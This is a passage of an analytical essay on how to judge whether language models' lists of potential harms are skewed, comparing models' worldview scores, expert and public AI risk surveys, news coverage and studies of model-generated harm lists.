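In a national sample of 1,800 Americans, egalitarian communitarians worried most about environmental risks and hierarchical individualists worried least. Kahan reports that worldviews explained such differences better than education, income or political ideology. He and his colleagues also ran an experiment on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about, and it showed that the same information can make people disagree more. Without any information, about 61% of each group thought the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks. After reading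 balanced arguments, 86% of hierarchical individualists thought so, but only 23% of egalitarian communitarians. These percentages are a statistical model's estimates for people with opposed values, and Sjöberg had already warned that comparing extreme groups can make a weak relationship look strong.

Kahan's idea of cultural availability is the most relevant to lists of risks. He starts from the availability heuristic and asks why some examples come to mind so easily. Far more American children drown by accident than die in accidental shootings, yet the shootings get more attention. After a school massacre, some people think harder about the danger of guns, and others about the danger of disarming law-abiding citizens. If Kahan is right, the same event can lead people to list different harms.

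His evidence for this is indirect, because it shows a bias in whom people believe rather than in which dangers they think of unprompted. He and his colleagues showed people the credentials of a fictional professor and an extract from the professor's book on climate change, nuclear waste or handguns. Participants were much more likely to call the professor a trustworthy expert when the extract agreed with the view typical of people who shared their values.

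Nearly all the tests of the theory share this weakness, although Douglas and Wildavsky made a claim about which dangers people notice.

### The worldview scores of language models

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, asked 28 models to rate their agreement with 640 statements, 160 for each of the four worldviews. The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Here are the lowest and highest averages among the nine models they report in most detail.

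| Worldview | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | 4.22 (InternLM2.5-20B) | 4.56 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Individualism | 3.90 (InternLM2.5-20B) | 4.21 (Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Hierarchy | 3.44 (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) | 3.69 (GPT-4o) |
| Fatalism | 2.57 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 3.09 (Phi-4) |

Li and colleagues conclude that models favour equality and personal autonomy, are lukewarm about hierarchy and generally reject fatalism. "Reject" is too strong, since most of the fatalism scores are just below neutral and two are slightly above it. The French sample averaged about 2.6 per statement, lower than eight of these nine models, though on a different set of fatalist items.

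A bigger problem is that the models agree with so much. Each of the nine averages between 3.6 and 3.8 across the four worldviews, even though these are rivals and agreement with some might be expected to go with disagreement with others. Brenot and colleagues had the same problem with their French participants, who tended to agree with hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism all at once. The researchers thought the questionnaire was probably the cause, since it had produced similar scores in Sweden, Brazil and Britain.

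A habit of agreeing would explain it. Suppose a model's answer to a statement is 3 + *t* + *a*, where *t* is its real leaning towards the worldview and *a* is its general tendency to agree. If every statement favours the worldview, the average score is 3 + *t* + *a*, and the researcher can't separate the leaning from the habit. Suppose instead that half the statements oppose the worldview. The model answers those with 3 − *t* + *a*, and the researcher reverses their scale by subtracting each answer from 6, which gives 3 + *t* − *a*. The average over both halves is 3 + *t*, so the habit cancels out.

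Kahan's short scales are balanced in this way. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write their statements. They asked it for twenty distinct statements on each of 32 topics, but never for any that opposed the worldview. Human experts then checked that the statements were clear and on topic, which does not test for balance. The questionnaire's internal consistency was above 99% for every worldview, but this offers little reassurance because very high values can arise when the items merely rephrase one question, as Brenot and colleagues noted. A habit of agreeing also makes answers look more consistent.

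This habit should raise all four scores by about the same amount, so it can't easily explain their order, but the wording of the statements could. The egalitarian topics include empathy for vulnerable groups and the pursuit of social justice, while the fatalist ones include social indifference and passive acceptance. A model trained to be polite and helpful would probably prefer the egalitarian statements whatever its view of society. GPT-4o also took the questionnaire it had written.

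Another result casts doubt on whether these scores measure stable views. Li and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers and told them how many of five other participants had agreed. InternLM2.5-20B's fatalism score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 when it was told that four had agreed, and Gemma 3 27B's individualism score fell from 4.04 to 2.98 when it was told that none had. Each change is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine models on the same worldview. The scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B changed much less.

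### A newer survey without the agreement problem

The models in that study are old. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two other psychological questionnaires to eight models, including newer systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither questionnaire uses grid and group.

One questionnaire measures whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. Unlike Li and colleagues' statements, it has a human benchmark, based on results from 5,171 adults. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four qualities. The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after later training, including instruction tuning. The earlier version rated the world about as good and safe as people do, while the tuned version rated it as worse and more dangerous. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that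 a model's outlook need not come from the text it first learned from. A model that rates the world as dangerous might list more harms, but that rating would not determine which ones.

The other questionnaire has 42 questions with 119 possible positions. It sets rival positions against one another, so a habit of agreeing is less likely to decide the result. All eight models described people as equal and the social and political order as unjust. These answers are better evidence of an egalitarian leaning than the high scores in the earlier study. However, there are no human results for comparison, and only two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism.

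Giving the models a role also changed their answers. The instruction "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards accepting hierarchical authority. This resembles the anthropologist Steve Rayner's version of cultural theory, in which worldviews belong to institutions and individuals take them up and drop them as they move between roles. Kahan rejects this version for people, but it seems a better fit for models. An official who tells a model to act as a fraud investigator may get a different worldview from one who tells it to act as a welfare adviser.

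### From a score to a list

Neither study examined lists of harms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used a questionnaire instead of open-ended conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested how safely the models respond to dangerous requests, but not which harms the models mention.

We also can't simply deduce the models' lists of risks from their worldview scores. In theory, a strongly egalitarian model should quickly think of structural harms, such as rules that push poor tenants out of their homes, while a strongly individualist one should think of officials prying into people's finances. But the models scored high on both worldviews, and the theory makes no clear prediction about them or about people who score high on rival scales.

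The obvious way to find out would be to collect scores and lists from many models and see whether they correlate. But if worldviews matter as little for models as they do for people, the correlation would be about 0.22, and a researcher would need about 155 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. There are not that many, since models share much of their training data and often descend from one another. It would be better to change the worldview of one model:

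1. Make several copies of an open model. Train one copy to endorse hierarchy, one egalitarianism and one individualism, using statements about how people should live together that never mention a danger. Train another on unrelated statements as a control.
2. Check with a balanced questionnaire that the copies now hold different worldviews.
3. In new conversations, describe dozens of plans neutrally and ask each copy what could go wrong. Repeat each question several times, because answers vary.
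4. Have people who do not know which copy wrote a list record which harms it contains and in what order. They should classify the harms using categories fixed in advance, such as disorder, unfair treatment and loss of freedom.
5. Finally, show every copy the same full set of harms and ask it to rate them.

The first step relies on training because telling a model "You are an egalitarian" just before asking about a plan would be a cue.

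Suppose the hierarchical copy lists undetected fraud far more often than the egalitarian copy does, but both rate it as equally serious when they see it. Then the worldview would affect what the model mentions but not how it ranks harms. If instead the copies answer the questionnaire very differently but produce the same lists, worldview scores would poorly predict what a model leaves out.

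## Against what can a list of harms be called skewed?

Calling a list of harms skewed means comparing it with a reference list, even if nobody says which one. The reference list is the set of harms, with or without weights, that a model's list ought to resemble.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a model's list is skewed, because they weigh the harms differently. In the invented city that uses software to flag benefit fraud, 150 tenants lose their homes and all 50,000 claimants have to prove their income every quarter. The evictions do more harm in total if losing a home is more than about 333 times (50,000 / 150) as bad as the extra paperwork. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad will want the evictions at the top of the list, while someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad will want the paperwork there.

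### Counting deaths and money

Lichtenstein and colleagues showed that students underestimated deaths from diabetes by comparing their estimates with official death statistics. Such statistics are fairly easy to check, but they leave out every harm that kills nobody, including all six in the fraud-software example. Financial losses cover more harms, but the same hardship costs fewer euros when it happens to poorer people. The relatives in Senegal and Bangladesh who cut back on food would therefore probably come near the bottom of a list ordered by money lost.

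Both measures also favour harms that have already happened and been counted. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that estimates put the yearly damage from cybercrime above $10 billion, but that there is no historical record from which to estimate the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

### What AI risk experts rank highest

Experts can at least estimate harms that have not happened yet. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

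The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who gave 20 points to level 2, 30 each to levels 3 and 4, and 20 to level 5 would have an expected severity of

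0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5

The five highest-ranked risks all averaged about that much, assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems into use | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
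| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 separates first place from fifth, so a model that listed these risks in a different order would not be skewed in any useful sense. The ranking also depends on what the experts assume. When they assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, the chance of catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, and environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were among the five most likely causes of catastrophe.

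Even the same panel can produce two different reference rankings. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the panelists to choose the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

The panel did not represent the world's population. Of the 211 experts whose region was recorded, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. More than two thirds of the panel were men. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other specialists.

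The severity scale is also skewed, because it has to compare very different harms. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 per death. The middle level starts at one death or $1 million, which implies $1 million per death. The rating of the city's paperwork also depends on which kind of harm is counted. As a restriction of people's rights, it looks like one of the "minor inconveniences" that count as negligible, however many people suffer them. But if 1,000 entitled claimants gave up and lost $2,000 each, the $2 million total would reach the middle level, alongside accidents that kill up to 99 people.

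Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster on this scale more easily than a gradual social change. If so, checking a model's list against the panel could hide the model's own preference for vivid harms.

### What the public mentions and fears

The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, which is a good reason to ask those groups about them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half of them read only about an everyday use, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and described something that could go wrong, so this was open elicitation with people instead of a model.

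The most common answers were that the output would be poor (27.8%) or that the chatbot would make something up (26.7%). Few people mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, though both are common in published incident reports. This may be partly because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and people seldom think of themselves as malicious. Participants were also unusually familiar with generative AI, which 93% already used.

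Participants' answers depended heavily on the situation. They thought of bodily injury in the recipe scenario, and of wasted time and false beliefs when the chatbot was helping with a trivia night. They brought up job losses (12.8%) and environmental damage (11.6%) more often when asked about the general impact of generative AI. A survey about AI in general may therefore be a poor standard for judging a list about one city's software.

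*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the public rated the risk to themselves at 35 and the academics at 19.

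| In ten years, AI... | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| independently drives cars | −11 | 36 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 18 | 40 |
| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 |
| independently writes scientific articles | 42 | 34 |
| divides society | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 74 | 61 |

The academics were more worried than the public about surveillance, social division and AI writing scientific articles, a task that is part of their own job, so they were not calmer about every harm.

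The academics also differed from the Delphi panel. Asked whether AI would destroy humanity within ten years, the academics averaged −76 and the public −20, on a scale where −100 meant it would not happen. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5%. The questions are not equivalent, because losing $100 billion would count as a catastrophe without destroying humanity. But the panel's members work on AI's risks, while the academics worked on AI more generally, so anyone who claims that a model disagrees with "the experts" has to specify which experts they mean.

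### Newspapers and incident databases

Researchers have also judged models' output against news coverage, which reflects what journalists choose to mention. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories, which yielded 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. These are the shares of articles that mentioned three of the categories.

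| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

A model that mentioned malicious use more often than socioeconomic harm would match the British press but look skewed next to the South African press. India and South Africa are far apart on two of the three categories, so the differences aren't simply between the West and everywhere else. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls and everything in Hindi, Zulu or Hebrew, so it is weak evidence of what most Indians read.

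The harms that news outlets cover vary with their politics as well as their geography. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often wrote about bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Two references can therefore include the same category of harm but differ on who is harmed.

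Incident databases, which collect reports of harm that AI systems have caused, are skewed too. Allaham and colleagues point out that many of the sources for the AI Incident Database, a well-known public collection, are newspaper articles, so it reflects journalists' choices about what to report. Incident databases also leave out harms that can't be tied to a specific event and date. Li and colleagues left AI's demand for resources out of their survey because it rarely shows up in any single incident. In the invented city, an eviction could become an incident report, but the quarterly paperwork probably never would, because it doesn't go wrong on any particular day.

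### Published catalogues and affected communities

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt to merge existing catalogues of AI risks. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 catalogues into the 24 kinds that the Delphi panel rated. Such a catalogue is useful for checking a list's coverage because it includes harms that have never made the news.

The repository's list of 24 kinds of risk is much less useful for deciding how much space each harm deserves. Six of the kinds concern failures of AI systems and only two concern privacy and security. A model that gave each kind one line would write three times as much about system failures, only because the compilers divided that subject more finely. How often catalogues mention a risk is also a poor guide to its severity. Misinformation was the least common of the seven broad categories in an earlier version of the repository, appearing in 46% of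 the documents, according to Allaham and colleagues, but the Delphi panel ranked false information fifth out of 24.

Catalogues can also overlook the same harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* argues that neither warnings about existential risk nor the usual lists of immediate harms adequately describe what AI could do to the global South, and it points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models. This is a scholarly argument, though, and doesn't replace asking Kenyans themselves.

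Testimony from the people affected can reveal harms that nobody has categorised yet. A claimant may mention that she spent a morning queuing to photocopy payslips, even if no taxonomy lists that as a harm. However, people can only report harms they know about. The same claimant might get scam calls for years without learning that an employee of the software supplier had sold her records. The organisers also choose whom to interview, and they may miss the relatives in Senegal, who are unlikely to be on the city's mailing list.

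### Is it a mistake to dread some harms more than others?

The reference would be easier to choose if the fears in public surveys were simply errors. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks many of them are. He argues that people who picture a terrible outcome tend to neglect how unlikely it is, and then demand protection from the wrong things. Suppose the city spends its whole safety budget on preventing the leak that led to the arrest of the refugee's brother, although the leak had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. It then has no money for staff who would have prevented ten evictions. On this view, the best reference is a careful estimate of how much harm each danger will do.

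Slovic, who mapped hazards by dread and unfamiliarity, answers that such fears reflect legitimate concerns that a death count omits, such as whether people agreed to a risk, can control it and share in its benefits. Counting deaths also involves choices. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose per miner, so whether mining became safer depends on whether one cares about the coal supply or the miners. Kahan adds that fears express people's views about how to live together, so officials who dismiss them as errors settle a political question without admitting it.

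Sunstein's best reply is that people's values don't make a wrong estimate correct. Many respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected a nuclear disaster to kill far more people than the official safety study estimated. If better information would reduce their fear, part of that fear was mistaken. Assessors can openly include any remaining concern, such as unfairness to people who never agreed to the risk, and weight it separately.

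The best answer to this is that facts and values are hard to separate, because people's values affect which facts they accept. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, balanced information increased the disagreement between opposed groups. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 lay people's and 46 experts' views on nanotechnology, in which differences in knowledge did not fully explain the disagreement. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to consider it riskier, which counts against the view that fear of AI is mostly ignorance.

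Sunstein is right that an assessment should correct false numbers, and Slovic is right that correct numbers won't settle the order of the list. But their dispute is mainly about how to rank and weigh harms, and their views often agree on which harms to mention. The city's paperwork belongs on the list by both standards, by Sunstein's because it burdens 50,000 people and by Slovic's because those people did not choose it and can't control it.

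### Do dramatic AI risks crowd out present ones?

There is a similar dispute about which AI risks deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the point more mildly, saying that thought experiments about superintelligence make wonderful stories, but a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

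Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the second and third experiments, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

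As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
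| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment's result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it rules out a large fall but not a small one. In all groups, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also reports that the public responds more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than to extinction.

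These experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but they used rating scales, on which someone can give ten out of ten to both extinction and biased hiring software. Space is limited in a list of three risks, as it is on a front page or in a budget. The experiments don't show whether dramatic risks push other harms off a short list. To test that, an experiment would have to ask for short lists.

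### Choosing and reporting a reference

Every possible reference has a slant, so anyone who calls a list skewed should name the reference they used, say why it fits the decision, and report the result against at least two references. An insurer setting premiums has good reason to use recorded losses. A city deciding whether to buy software should give more weight to testimony from claimants, and a government preparing for events that have never happened has little choice but to consult experts.

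The two references should be as independent as possible. A newspaper archive and an incident database built from newspapers are closer to one reference than two. Two studies that use the same categories can also agree because those categories leave out the missing harm.

If a model mentions emotional dependence on chatbots in most of its lists about AI, it could look alarmist or perceptive depending on the reference, so one comparison isn't enough. The harm would seem overrepresented compared with the news, because overreliance and loss of human control together appeared in only about 8% of the average country's articles. It would also seem overrepresented compared with the Delphi panel's severity ranking. But the German public rated loneliness as a much greater risk than the academics did, and the Delphi panel put overreliance eighth among its concerns. Those results would make the model's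 emphasis look more reasonable.

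## What do models list when no one names the harms?

Few researchers have asked a model an open question about harm and then counted the answers. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) did this for 514 descriptions of AI systems and compared the answers with harms reported in the news.

### One harm for each system

The test had five steps:

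1. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI that 266 news outlets in 30 countries published between January 2020 and June 2023. About a fifth of them, 17,590, mentioned something negative.
2. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, summarised each of those articles twice. One summary gave the harms in the article. The other described the technology, its uses and the people involved, and left out any concerns.
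3. The researchers paired every description with each harm from the same article, which made 37,689 pairs, and kept 514 random pairs for the test.
4. They showed a model each of the 514 descriptions and told it to write "a single negative impact of this technology" in one sentence.
5. Software grouped the harms from the news into ten categories by the similarity of their wording, and the researchers named the categories. They then sorted the models' answers into the same ten by hand.

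Two of the models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned and answered without seeing any examples. The other two, GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B, first received extra training on about 32,000 of the remaining pairs. The table gives each category's percentage of the harms. The ratio is GPT-4's percentage divided by the news percentage.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Ratio | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, trained on news | Mistral-7B, trained on news |
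|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 42.0 | 26.7 | 0.6 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 23.7 | 1.4 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Economic | 9.9 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| AI governance | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
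| Security | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| AI-generated content | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Economic harms, such as lost jobs, came up 2.5 times as often in GPT-4's answers as in the news. Societal harms, which include disinformation and faked recordings of real people, came up only 0.6 times as often. Among the categories that appeared in GPT-4's answers at all, governance had the largest proportional gap. It covers weak regulation and systems that nobody can explain or answer for, and it makes up 37 of the 514 harms from the news but only 4 of GPT-4's answers.

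Two categories never appeared in GPT-4's answers. This is unlikely to be chance. If autonomous system safety came up as often in GPT-4's answers as in the news, the probability of its being absent from all 514 answers would be about 1 in 400. But if it came up once in every 500 answers on average, that probability would be more than one in three, so "never" here may just mean "very rarely".

Reading the answers one at a time would not have revealed any of this. Allaham and Diakopoulos judged 99% of the harms GPT-4 listed to be very plausible and 94% to be very relevant to the people involved.

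### Lost jobs before crashes

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used the same data in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* and gave examples of the models' answers. For one description, of driverless cars being tested in San Francisco and other American cities, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct both listed possible job losses among professional drivers. The Mistral-7B trained on news listed a possible increase in accidents.

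GPT-4 often listed economic harms, whereas research on how people perceive risk would have suggested more answers about vivid harms such as crashes. Job losses are less vivid because they spread across a whole trade over many years. GPT-4's answers also fit badly with the idea that models list vivid harms first.

The table can't refute that idea, though, because its categories don't separate vivid harms from diffuse ones. Blackmail with a faked video and a slow loss of public trust both count as societal. Testing the idea would require classifying each of the 514 answers as vivid or diffuse.

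### Measuring the distance between two lists

Ten ratios per model are awkward to compare. Total variation distance reduces them to one number, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages:

*TV* = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + … + |*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ|)

Here *p*₁ is the first category's percentage in the model's answers, *q*₁ is its percentage in the reference list, and *n* is the number of categories. The distance is 0 if the two lists divide their harms in the same way and 100 if they have no category in common. The formula halves the sum because every answer too many in one category is an answer too few in another. For GPT-4 and the news, in the order of the table, it gives

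½ × (15.4 + 7.2 + 14.6 + 2.1 + 6.4 + 2.7 + 2.5 + 1.2 + 1.9 + 1.2) = 27.6

To match the news, about 142 of GPT-4's 514 answers would have to move to a different category.

The distance from the news is 27.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 12.6 for the GPT-3 trained on news and 10.5 for the Mistral-7B trained on news. Two random samples of 514 harms from the same source would differ by about 6 points on average, so the 10.5-point distance is not far above chance. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct are only 14 points apart, so much of their difference from the news is in the same direction.

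As expected, the other two models came closer, since they had learned from the same collection of articles. Some test descriptions may also have appeared in their training with a different harm attached, because the researchers divided the data by pair and not by article. A list that resembles the news can still be incomplete. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that their news categories lack some harms that researchers have described, such as alienation and loss of agency.

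Allaham and Diakopoulos compared the lists using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every category has an equal share and close to 1 when one category has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.51 for the news and 0.55 for GPT-4, so the two were similarly concentrated, but it doesn't measure which categories are large. If a model matched the news except that the percentages for societal harm and security were swapped, its coefficient would still be 0.51, although its total variation distance from the news would be about 40 points.

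### How much of the gap comes from the test?

Asking a model for only one harm shows only the harm it lists first. Suppose a model always lists lost jobs first and crashes second when it reads about driverless cars. If a researcher asks it for one harm from each of ten driverless taxi services, it will mention lost jobs ten times and never mention crashes. If the researcher asks for two harms from each service, it will mention each harm ten times.

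The articles had no such limit and contained 2.1 harms each on average. The reference list counts these harms equally, regardless of order. GPT-4 might therefore have named the missing categories second or third in a longer answer. The first harm it names still matters to a user who wants a short answer, but these results don't show what a list of ten would leave out.

The descriptions may have influenced the answers too. The one for driverless cars mentions that they obey traffic rules, which could have made models less likely to list crashes. Another, about AI in general, lists occupations from radiologist to software engineer. That might have prompted answers about job losses, although GPT-4 listed fake news as the harm.

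The same description casts doubt on the governance result. The Mistral-7B trained on news listed the need for rules to stop people from using AI for purposes such as fake news, while GPT-4 listed the fake news itself. Journalists often complain that an industry lacks rules, and the governance category includes those complaints, but a missing rule is not exactly a negative impact of a technology. GPT-4 arguably followed the instruction better. However, the category also includes decisions that nobody can explain, which would harm a claimant whose benefits stop.

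The societal category is even harder to interpret. It combines disinformation, defamation and fraud with the misidentification of people of colour and transgender people, while wrongful convictions of Black men after false facial recognition matches count as physical and digital harms. Because discrimination is split between these categories, the table can't show whether GPT-4 mentions it more or less often than news reports do. Environmental damage falls under miscellaneous.

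Other classifications have similar problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares a language model's labels with those of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Many of the apparent mistakes were defensible, because one risk can belong in several categories. The choice of categories can change the result a great deal. If Allaham and Diakopoulos had combined societal and economic harms, GPT-4's distance from the news would have been 13 points instead of 28, because the model mentioned one less often than the news did and the other more often.

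The articles are a narrow sample. American outlets published 40% of them and Indian outlets 24%, and all were in English. The search terms, which included "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", limit the result to the kinds of AI that journalists were writing about in those years. They do not explain the gap, because the models and the news covered the same systems.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. The figures are good evidence of how GPT-4 answered one question, but weak evidence about the models people use now.

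### Comparing models' lists with people's

People given the same task as the model are a closer comparison than news articles, which don't try to foresee what could go wrong with a plan. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) used lists from eight workshops in which 45 people who work with AI, most of them professionals or researchers, thought of risks from companion chatbots. The participants started with a blank page and produced 244 risks.

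The researchers then had several systems built on language models list risks for the same kind of chatbot. For each human-written risk, they used software to find the five most similar model-written ones and checked by hand whether any had the same meaning. Only 108 of the 244 human-written risks (44%) matched a risk from any of the systems.

The systems' combined lists matched 44% of the 244 risks that people identified. A second group of people would not have produced the same 244 risks either, so whether 44% is high depends on how much two groups' lists usually overlap. It is impressive if one workshop typically thinks of 30% of another's risks, but poor if it thinks of 70%. The figure also doesn't count any risks that the models found and no participant did.

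In Zhou and colleagues' study, five outside experts scored risks for novelty on a five-point scale. The simplest system, a single model given the role of an expert and a list of the people concerned, scored about 1.1 points lower than the best system, in which many copies of a model played different people and passed their ideas on. The experts scored only risks that matched one from the human workshops, so a model received no credit for a harm that nobody there had thought of.

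A model in the role of a product manager named the risk that the chatbot would not fit existing infrastructure, which received the lowest possible score for novelty. One in the role of a parent named the risk that a child would rely on the chatbot too much and fail to develop friendships, which received the highest. A model can evidently identify the second kind of harm, but whether it does may depend on the role it is given.

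In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues expected a similar problem when they asked GPT-4 to list uses of facial recognition. They thought it would keep to the best-known uses, so they gave it 46 areas of life to consider, from education to social media. Its list covered 96% of the uses they had found in the scientific literature. However, the study looked at uses rather than harms, and they had not tested whether GPT-4 would keep to the best-known uses without the 46 areas.

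People's lists can be generic as well. Zhou and colleagues gave a report with some starting risks to 11 teams of young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams received risks from the workshops, and six received the same number of risks from the network of simulated people. The teams then worked out what each risk might lead to.

| Average number of risks per team | Started from people's risks | Started from models' risks |
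|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-level consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-level consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental risks | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Privacy and security risks | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The teams that started from the models' risks explored indirect harms further, while the other teams found slightly more about privacy and security. This counts against the assumption that human lists are naturally broader. But there were only 11 teams, so one or two talkative groups could account for much of the difference. The models' risks also came from an elaborate system, so an official who types a single question into a chatbot would not get the same list.

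### When the product works as intended

Outside AI, researchers have mostly asked experts to judge the quality of a model's list, rather than checking what it omits. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 identify how six consumer products, including hammers, bath toys and window blinds, could fail. They then surveyed product safety professionals about the output. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming possible failures and precautions than at most other tasks, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. A few other models showed similar strengths and weaknesses.

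*Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen) compared GPT-4 with 16 risk experts from Finnish construction companies through anonymous peer review. GPT-4's plans scored significantly higher than the human average. Reviewers can easily overlook a missing harm, so high scores do not show that the lists were complete.

Product recalls would allow a stricter test, because they record what went wrong. Collier and colleagues used American recall data to choose their products. They mention that 1.6 million dry-erase boards were recalled because a thin metal layer could come loose and cut people. A researcher could hide such records from a model, ask what might go wrong with a dry-erase board, and count how many of the recorded dangers it lists.

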